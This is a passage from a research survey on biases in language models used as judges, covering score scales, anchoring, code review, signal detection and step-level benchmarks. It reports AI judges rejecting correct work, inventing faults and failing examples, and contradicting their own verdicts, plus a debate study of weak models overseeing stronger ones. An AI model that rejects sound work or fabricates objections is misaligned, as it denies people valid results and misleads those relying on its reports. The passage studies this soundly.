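A direct test on reasoning steps would require fairly few resources. Researchers could give the judge partial chains already known to be sound or unsound and vary the share of negative examples in its prompt from none to all. At each level, they could try several sets of examples and vary which verdict comes last. Recording the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts would also let them detect shifts too small to change a "Yes" to a "No".

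## Numerical scores and the scored examples placed beside them

The judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested could only accept or reject an answer. Many judges give a number instead, and the demonstrations in their prompts have scores too, such as 4 out of 5. A skewed prompt for such a judge would contain mostly low-scored demonstrations. The experiments in this section come close to testing the effect of such a prompt. Researchers changed the scale, added one scored example, or showed the judge an earlier score. The judges scored only whole texts, such as answers, summaries or translations, not partial chains of reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about how judges score individual steps.

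### Favourite numbers

Language models write some numbers more often than others, almost regardless of what they are scoring. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, attribute part of this bias to training. They compared four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The models scored translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. Before this training, the scores varied a lot, possibly because the models followed instructions poorly and answered almost at random. Afterward, most scores were around 8, even for datasets that humans had rated quite differently.

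To measure this, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit in one sharp peak. For translations from English into German, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. Further training raised the kurtosis of scores from Google's Gemma model from 0.3 to 128, and their correlation with the human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08. The other three models' scores also became more peaked, but their correlation with the human scores rose. A judge that gives most texts the same score can therefore still be useful, as long as it has good reasons for the exceptions. But it is harder to choose a decision threshold for such a judge. If nearly every text gets an 8, a threshold of 7 accepts almost everything and a threshold of 9 rejects almost everything.

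Judges differ in which scores they tend to give. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges avoid both ends of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the whole range.

To find which numbers a model favours, Asato and colleagues gave five open models ten differently worded requests for a random whole number on the judge's scale and recorded the probability of each number. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus, a model trained to evaluate text, preferred the highest number, Gemma preferred both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral usually preferred 1. These preferences changed with the range and when the request began with a description of the scoring task.

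The correction makes a model's favourite numbers less likely. If *p*(*y*) is the judge's probability for the score *y*, and *r*(*y*) is its probability of picking *y* as a random number, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \frac{p(y)/r(y)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{k} p(k)/r(k)^{\lambda}}$$

The strength *λ* is tuned on texts with human scores. At *λ* = 1, the method is the same as contextual calibration, except that it uses a request for a random number instead of an empty input. Suppose that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 3 picks 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and that it gives a text those scores with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. At *λ* = 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. The most likely score drops from 3 to 2, and the mean from 2.4 to 2.1.

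With the task description included, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores for sentence similarity from 0.62 to 0.72, a larger gain than contextual calibration gave. Most of the gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average correlation for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

The correction hardly helped when the models rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Humans gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave mostly 3. These four models rarely picked 3 as a random number, so the correction made them even more likely to give it as a score.

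### Where the scale ends

A preference for round numbers can lower scores across the board. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many ranges and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The answers included solutions to maths, science and programming problems. On the range from 0 to 5, the judge gave the maximum to 78.9% of answers. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80:

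$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80$$

On this range, 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 100. An unusual maximum did little harm if it was close to a round number. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to 95 out of 100.

A program with a threshold of 90 would thus reject answers that the judge considered excellent, even though the prompt contained no negative examples. The best remedy was to tell the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. For the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests. The instruction is presumably easier to apply when an answer can be plainly right, which is a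 reason to expect it to help with reasoning steps too.

Few people would choose a range like 6.2 to 7.2, but judges' agreement with humans also varies between common ranges. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six benchmarks, agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on one from 0 to 10.

A judge's rankings can be much more stable than its scores. Kim and colleagues also tested how well judges separated right from wrong answers to science and maths questions. Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.875, not far below GPT-5.4's 0.934. But when the scoring range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 88.0% of Gemma's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* compared three prompts with different scales for two GPT-OSS judges, averaging 64 scores per solution. The rankings from any two prompts had a correlation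 above 0.9. A score threshold would still have to change with the scale.

### Turning the scale upside down

A judge that follows the descriptions in its prompt should give equivalent ratings whichever number stands for "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They converted each reversed score *s* to 6 − *s* and compared it with the normal score. A judge that tended to write 4 regardless of its meaning would do so on both scales, but the reversed 4 would convert to 2, so the judge would look lenient on the normal scale and harsh on the reversed one.

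Judges' scores also vary when the prompt stays the same, so results on the reversed scale should be compared with a repeat of the normal prompt. When scoring summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score on 97.7% of repeats but only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement on the reversed scale, 81.9%, but it gave the same score on only 86.2% of repeats, so the reversal lowered its agreement by only about 4 points.

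The study tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The largest loss was 33.3 points, for Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale. Losses tended to be smallest on JudgeBench, where the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first and then check every step of the response. Of these tests, this one came closest to judging steps, but the judge still gave one score to the whole response. The study counted how many scores changed but not whether they rose or fell, so it can't show which direction of the scale makes judges harsher.

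Averaging a normal score with a converted reversed score gave higher accuracy than a single normal score in 17 of 21 comparisons. Much of that gain may come from using two scores instead of one. In 20 further comparisons with equal numbers of scores, mixing the directions never clearly beat both alternatives (two normal scores and two reversed scores).

### A reference answer with a score attached

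Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) begin *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with an observation from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, where they were using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted. They don't report the size or direction of the shift.

Their experiments tested three other changes to the prompt. They listed the descriptions of the scores from 5 to 1 or in random order instead of from 1 to 5, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score. Five judges scored 5,421 answers from four collections. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on the largest collection, BiGGen Bench:

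| Judge | Order 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

When reversing the order changed one of GPT-4o's scores, the score moved by 1.2 points on average. Some scores would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same, and Li and colleagues don't subtract those changes. In the scale-reversal study, which used the same collection, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 94% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 81%.

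Changing the order of the descriptions or the choice of labels altered many individual scores but, except with Qwen3-8B, had little effect on how often the judge gave each score, so these changes added noise more than harshness. Scored reference answers shifted the whole distribution. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, judges tended to give scores close to it, most clearly DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, so a reference that pulled its scores toward 2 would make it much harsher.

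A reference with full marks pulled scores toward its own much less strongly. It still changed more scores than any other alteration in the table for four of the five judges, but it also brought the judges' rankings closest to those of humans. Many of the changes were probably corrections, so a high rate of changed scores does not by itself show that the judging got worse.

A reference answer also differs from a demonstration in that it answers the same question as the text being judged. For each score from 1 to 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to match the score's description and checking the match. The references with low scores were therefore worse answers, so the pull on the judge's score could come from the reference's score or from similarities between the reference and the judged answer. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate these two explanations.

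### One good or bad example from another question

Lail and Markham (2026) of the company Composo AI used examples closer to ordinary demonstrations in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They tested GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question has four answers, one of which is the best. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and its choice counted as correct only if the best answer alone had the highest score.

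In some runs, the prompt also contained an example answer to a different question, with the score GPT-5.4 had given it. These runs used a good answer, a bad one, or one of each. Another version took the example from a different category of question, such as safety instead of maths.

| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
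| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

A bad example appeared to help slightly more than a good one. Lail and Markham suggest that it may be easier for a judge to tell an answer from a known bad one than to match it to a good one. But each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

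The result doesn't measure harshness, because it depends only on which of the four answers scores highest, and that would not change if all four scores dropped equally. The "bad" examples also may not have had low scores, since they were shown with whatever scores GPT-5.4 had given them. Reporting the average score under each prompt would have shown whether the examples raised or lowered scores overall.

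Averaging eight scores helped far more than any example. It reduced the share of questions with a tie from 20.4% to 4.5%, and most of the gain in accuracy came with the first three scores. Once scores were averaged, the examples made almost no difference. Lail and Markham's explanation is that examples and averaging both reduce random variation in the scores, so a judge that already averages gains little from an example. Averaging would not correct the error if an example lowered all eight scores.

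Telling the judge what to look for in one sentence helped more than giving it an example, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one score per answer and 83.6% with eight. For maths questions, the sentence told the judge to check that the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 75.3% to 68.1%. These figures are rough because there were only 183 maths questions.

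### Showing the judge an earlier score

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an answer closer to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip looked for a similar effect in language models used as judges. They ran 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable score.

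Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of fair to good quality. In one version of the prompt, the judge saw only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, a note said that the text was a revision and gave the number of the attempt and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text, but the judge did not know this. The table shows how the note changed the results:

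| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Ahmad and colleagues used as their judge. Mostly-no examples did not make it harsher either. It may be hard to make this model harsher, in which case the same examples could have more effect on other judges.

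Gemma-2-9B's average score fell much less than DeepSeek-R1's, but its pass rate fell more, presumably because more of its scores were just above 4. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

These drops may reflect a pull toward the earlier number, but every earlier score was a failing one, so the judges may instead have become stricter because they treated the text as a revision of failed work. Showing judges earlier scores above their usual ones would help to tell these explanations apart, since a rise in the new scores would indicate a pull toward the number. The note also contained more than the score, and Kapetanovic and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the number's effect.

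Evidence is mixed on whether a lower earlier score reduces the new score more. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average was 5.00 without the note and 4.36 with it. The first digit of its score changed from mostly 5 to almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the presence of the note mattered more than the number in it. But they analysed only the first digit, which is the same for 4.2 and 4.8. For one summary, the same judge's score fell by about 0.27 for each point the earlier score dropped. At that rate, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new one by nearly 0.8 more than an earlier score of 3.9 did.

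They tried two remedies on that summary: asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring, and telling it to disregard earlier scores and attempts. Neither reduced the drop, which was 0.43 with the original prompt, 0.63 with the analysis and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, lower earlier scores no longer caused larger drops, but the note still lowered the score by about the same amount on average.

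The warning worked better on a classification task from the company's own business. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from advertising campaigns into three classes, one of them for prohibited content. On 219 messages, showing it a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis gave lower accuracy than the original prompt in both cases (68.0% without the label and 62.6% with it). On another 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

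The surest way to keep a judge's earlier scores from influencing its later ones is to leave the earlier scores out of the prompt. This matters in a search over partial chains of reasoning, because the judge scores each chain again after every new step. If the prompt included the earlier step scores, one score that was too low could lower the next, and a single mistake could keep a sound chain's scores low. No one appears to have tested this on reasoning steps.

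## Code review and other cases where judges reject sound work

In experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a note about an earlier low score made most judges harsher, although the prompt had no demonstrations. Asking a judge to explain its verdict can have a much larger effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs did what a written description required. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one collection. When also told to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73%.

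### Checking code without running it

The programs came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. For each of more than 700 tasks, there was a correct program and a faulty one. The judge saw the description and one program but could not run it. Jin and Chen compared three prompts:

1. The direct prompt asked whether the code met the requirement and allowed only "Yes" or "No".
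2. The explanation prompt asked for the same verdict, followed by a short reason.
3. The full prompt asked for the verdict and then, if it was "No", for an explanation and corrected code.

The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected:

| Judge | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, explain | HumanEval, full | MBPP, direct | MBPP, explain | MBPP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
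| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

All five judges rejected more correct programs with the full prompt than with the direct one. These prompts had no demonstrations, so label skew can't be the cause. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the full prompt removed all 4 false acceptances but raised false rejections from 43 to 120.

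Asking only for an explanation made Mistral less likely to reject correct code in all three collections, but on HumanEval it also raised the share of faulty programs that Mistral accepted from 6.7% to 14.6%. It made Llama-3.1-8B much harsher, although neither examples with mostly "no" answers nor an earlier low score had done so.

The judges gave their verdict before the explanation, so a mistake in the explanation could not have caused the rejection. The request alone changed the verdict, possibly because the full prompt gives a model something to do only if it answers "No".

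### Faults that were not there

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the description, 13.2% on an imagined boundary error, such as "<" in place of "≤", and 11.7% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare.

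Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, it answered "No" and then described the code as correct. Gemini usually did the opposite, answering "Yes" and then listing faults.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can have more than one sensible reading. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) flagged problems, most often ambiguous descriptions, in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, another code collection. But ambiguity can't explain why the same judge rejected nearly three times as many of the same programs when it was asked for a fix.

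### Running the judge's own fix

A proposed fix makes a vague objection testable. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs whenever the judge answers "No" and supplies corrected code. It runs both programs on the collection's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the verdict becomes "Yes".
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the verdict also becomes "Yes".
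- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's own tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

The five judges' average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The judges missed only slightly more errors. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on HumanEval rose from 0% to 1.8%, and on QuixBugs four of the five judges each accepted one more faulty program, an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

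These results overstate the filter's practical value, because it used the tests that come with each collection, and anyone with such good tests hardly needs a judge. Partial chains of reasoning seldom come with tests, but a weaker version of the idea, which Jin and Chen did not try, might work for calculations. If a judge rejects "48 − 30 = 18" and its corrected step also ends in 18, the program could discard the rejection.

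### Stricter, or better at finding errors?

A judge that rejects more work will usually catch more errors, so a high catch rate doesn't show that it can tell sound work from unsound. Suppose judge A catches 90% of errors but rejects 60% of sound steps, while judge B catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of sound steps. Judge B is better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, even though it catches fewer errors.

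Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, offers a way to compare them. It assumes that each step arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge, and that the judge rejects the step if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound steps and another, further up, for unsound ones. If the curves have equal spread, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

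$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of sound steps rejected})$$

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A larger *d*′ means better discrimination, and moving the threshold doesn't change *d*′.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90% | 70% |
| Sound steps rejected | 60% | 10% |
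| *d*′ | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| AUROC implied by *d*′ | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sound steps rejected at a threshold that catches 90% of errors | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught at a threshold that rejects 10% of sound steps | 40% | 70% |

Judge B is better than judge A at telling sound steps from errors, even though it misses three times as many errors at its current threshold. If B's threshold were strict enough to catch 90% of errors, B would reject only half as many sound steps as A. Adjusting the threshold requires a judge that gives scores. Trying several thresholds on labelled steps is safer than relying on the bell curves.

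Among 100 steps, of which 80 are sound, A catches 18 of the 20 errors and rejects 48 sound steps, while B catches 14 errors and rejects 8 sound steps. A therefore catches 4 more errors but rejects 40 more sound steps. Used as it stands, A is the better choice only if missing an error is more than ten times as harmful as rejecting a sound step.

Calculated the same way, with the usual small correction for rates of 0% or 100%, GPT-4o's *d*′ on HumanEval was about 2.6 with the direct prompt and 2.1 with the full one. The full prompt made GPT-4o stricter but no better at recognising faulty code.

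### "Not proved" treated as "wrong"

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this theory to study how an account of how someone reached an answer affects a judge. An assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The judge saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the judge was always shown a review that revealed the problem.

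In some versions the judge also saw a "trace", a list of the checks that the assistant claimed to have made. The researchers wrote the traces from templates, so they added no evidence. The table averages five judges, on the versions where the reviews did not name the restaurant:

| Trace | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 |
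| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 |
| The same, plus a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 |

A confident trace made the judge more likely to reject sound work. The errors were easy to find, so the experiment can't show whether a trace would help to hide a subtle one. The size of the effect varied widely between judges. With the longest trace instead of none, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

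About 60% of the false rejections in these versions included the complaint that the judge could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint and, with the longest trace, cut Qwen's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. But even with the names, longer traces led three of the five judges to reject sound recommendations more often.

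In roughly half of the remaining false rejections, the judge's stated reason was that no review positively confirmed one of the requirements. It treated missing confirmation as evidence of a fault. A judge of reasoning steps that did the same would guide a search poorly, because solutions routinely use known facts without proving them, and a partial chain has not yet established its answer.

The judge's stated confidence does not always help identify these mistakes. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma-3-27B's was more useful, averaging 15.7 points lower for false rejections than for correct acceptances.

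Chen and colleagues also calculated that if half of the recommendations are sound, the extra strictness from including the detailed trace is worthwhile only when a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

### Strict wording and unfavourable remarks

Telling a judge to be strict can lower its scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score answers to questions from nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 1 to 10. One prompt asked for a "fair" judge. Another asked for a "very strict" one and said that "only truly exceptional answers deserve a score of 7 or higher". The strict wording lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5.

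A program that accepted scores of 7 or more would accept the average answer with the first prompt and reject it with the second. Xu and colleagues did not compare the scores with the correctness of the answers, so their results don't show how often correct answers would be rejected. The wording also seems unsuitable for reasoning steps. The step "48 − 30 = 18" is correct but not exceptional, so a judge that followed the instruction would score it below 7.

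The main experiment kept the prompt fixed and added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a note that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer, or a claim that it came from the old model GPT-2. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable ones raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24. The figures for favourable cues exclude two kinds that lowered scores. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 5.84 to 4.28 when a note said reviewers had disliked the answer, and to 5.38 when it said they had liked it. Human raters judged the answers about equally good with and without such notes.

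Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside three open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. An unfavourable cue shifted these numbers in a consistent direction. Adding the same shift while the model read an answer without a cue lowered the answer's score, and subtracting it while the model read an answer with a cue returned the score nearly to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

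The internal numbers could also help predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to fit it, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. A check like this could flag doubtful rejections, but only for models whose internals can be inspected.

### Overruling pedantic objections

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system with a filter for judges that object to trivial matters. The system rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem, and a separate judge checks it. Because the judges are prompted to look for errors, they are also likely to object to harmless shortcuts.

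A judge that rejects a step must list every objection as a numbered point. The filter then decides whether each point is substantive or pedantic, and it overturns the rejection only if every point is pedantic. If the rejection stands, the system can still accept the step when a standard convention of the field, with a published source, would fully answer the objection, and it then records that convention as an assumption.

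The filter could also overturn a correct rejection, and Saldivar and Slivinski list this among the ways the system can fail. They did not test the system without the filter, so we don't know how many errors the filter lets through or how many sound steps it saves. The system's judges caught 90 of 95 planted errors, one per solution, while the same model judging each solution as a whole caught 79. Most of the gain came from hidden assumptions, where the judges caught 29 of 32 instead of 20.

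Even with the filter, Theoria turned away many right answers. On 185 expert-level exam questions, another model had answered 155 correctly and 30 incorrectly. The table compares Theoria with Claude Opus, which judged each answer as a whole and had instructions to abstain if unsure:

| | Wrong answers turned away | Right answers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 22 of 30 | 58 of 155 |
| Claude Opus | 16 of 30 | 21 of 155 |

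Theoria was stricter than Opus, but these counts give it a *d*′ of about 0.9, compared with 1.2 for Opus. With only 30 wrong answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Theoria also declines an answer when it can't put the reasoning into its format, so not all of the 58 were rejections by a judge.

### A debate study with the opposite pattern

Other judges mostly err by accepting too much. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In all five pairings of models, the critic's false acceptances outnumbered its false rejections:

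| Critic | Task | False acceptances (share of all answers) | False rejections (share of all answers) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 17.3% | 3.0% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 7.2% | 3.5% | 27% | 5% |
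| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 13.0% | 10.7% | 37% | 16% |

Most of the proposed answers were right, so the critics had more chances to make false rejections than false acceptances. The imbalance is larger in the last two columns, which adjust for this. The weaker judges showed the same pattern after a full debate, again in all five pairings.

The pattern reversed in 3 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format, and in two of those the judge saw the answer without any arguments. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers in this format and wrongly accepted 16.0%. When it also read the critic's opening statement, its false rejections fell to 0.8% and its false acceptances rose to 19.2%, so it became more lenient and made fewer errors overall.

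Three differences may explain why these models accepted so many programs when those in Jin and Chen's study rejected so many. These models were mostly newer, and the errors were probably harder to find because they were a strong model's own mistakes rather than bugs planted in short programs. The instructions also differed, as Elasky and colleagues told the judges to name a specific failing input before rejecting a program and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

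False rejections occurred even with these instructions. The same prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself, and Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented a failing example to comply. It rejected one correct program for supposedly overwriting the last item of a list, although the line above the supposed bug prevented that.

When this judge saw only the answer, removing all four instructions raised its score from 0.66 to 0.75 on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The same change lowered the score of another judge, gpt-oss-20B, from 0.79 to 0.72, partly because more of its replies broke the required format.

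## Benchmarks that ask judges to find the wrong step

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study gave one verdict on a whole program or puzzle answer. A search over partial chains needs verdicts on single steps, and several benchmarks measure how reliable those verdicts are. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 written solutions to maths problems, and the judge must name the earliest wrong step in each or say that there is none.

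### Naming the earliest error

One problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, since cosine repeats every 360°. It then uses the equation cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which is false. For 30°, the two sides are 0.87 and −0.87. The judge has to name this step but doesn't have to assess the later ones, which rely on the false equation.

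Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH (mostly competition problems) and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in maths marked the errors, using the reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and one or two more checked it if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed. They discarded about 30%, so the most debatable cases are missing.

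On hard problems, a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, 51.8% contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. A scorer trained on counts of successful continuations would rate many of these wrong steps as good.

### A score that penalises one-sided judges

Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

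$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A judge that rejects nearly everything might reach 95% accuracy on flawed solutions and 20% on sound ones. The harmonic mean of these accuracies is 2 × 95 × 20 / 115 = 33, well below the ordinary average of 57.5. A judge that rejects every solution or accepts every solution gets zero. Swapping the two accuracies also gives 33, so the harmonic mean alone can't show whether a judge is harsh or lenient.

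The table gives both parts, in percent, for the easiest collection and for OlympiadBench. The last column is the average score over all four collections.

| Model | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, sound | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 6.2 | 32.4 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7 | 100.0 | 2.1 | 99.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8 | 96.9 | 38.7 | 92.6 | 61.2 |
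| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B (trained) | 32.4 | 91.7 | 15.0 | 71.1 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (trained) | 61.8 | 82.9 | 17.9 | 31.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (trained) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have nearly the same average score, even though the first rejected almost every solution and the second accepted almost every one. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B also have similar averages, but on OlympiadBench GPT-4o rejected 41.6% of the sound solutions and Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 7.4%. A search that pruned every chain with a flagged step would therefore lose far more sound chains with GPT-4o as its judge than with Qwen2.5-72B.

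The figures for the open models prompted as judges come from majority votes over eight replies. Voting made Llama-3.1-8B harsher, lowering the share of sound GSM8K solutions it accepted from 17.1% with a single reply to 6.2%.

Most of the process reward models did worse than the better of the prompted judges, particularly on hard problems. Math-Shepherd was trained on counts of successful continuations. The best process reward model was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

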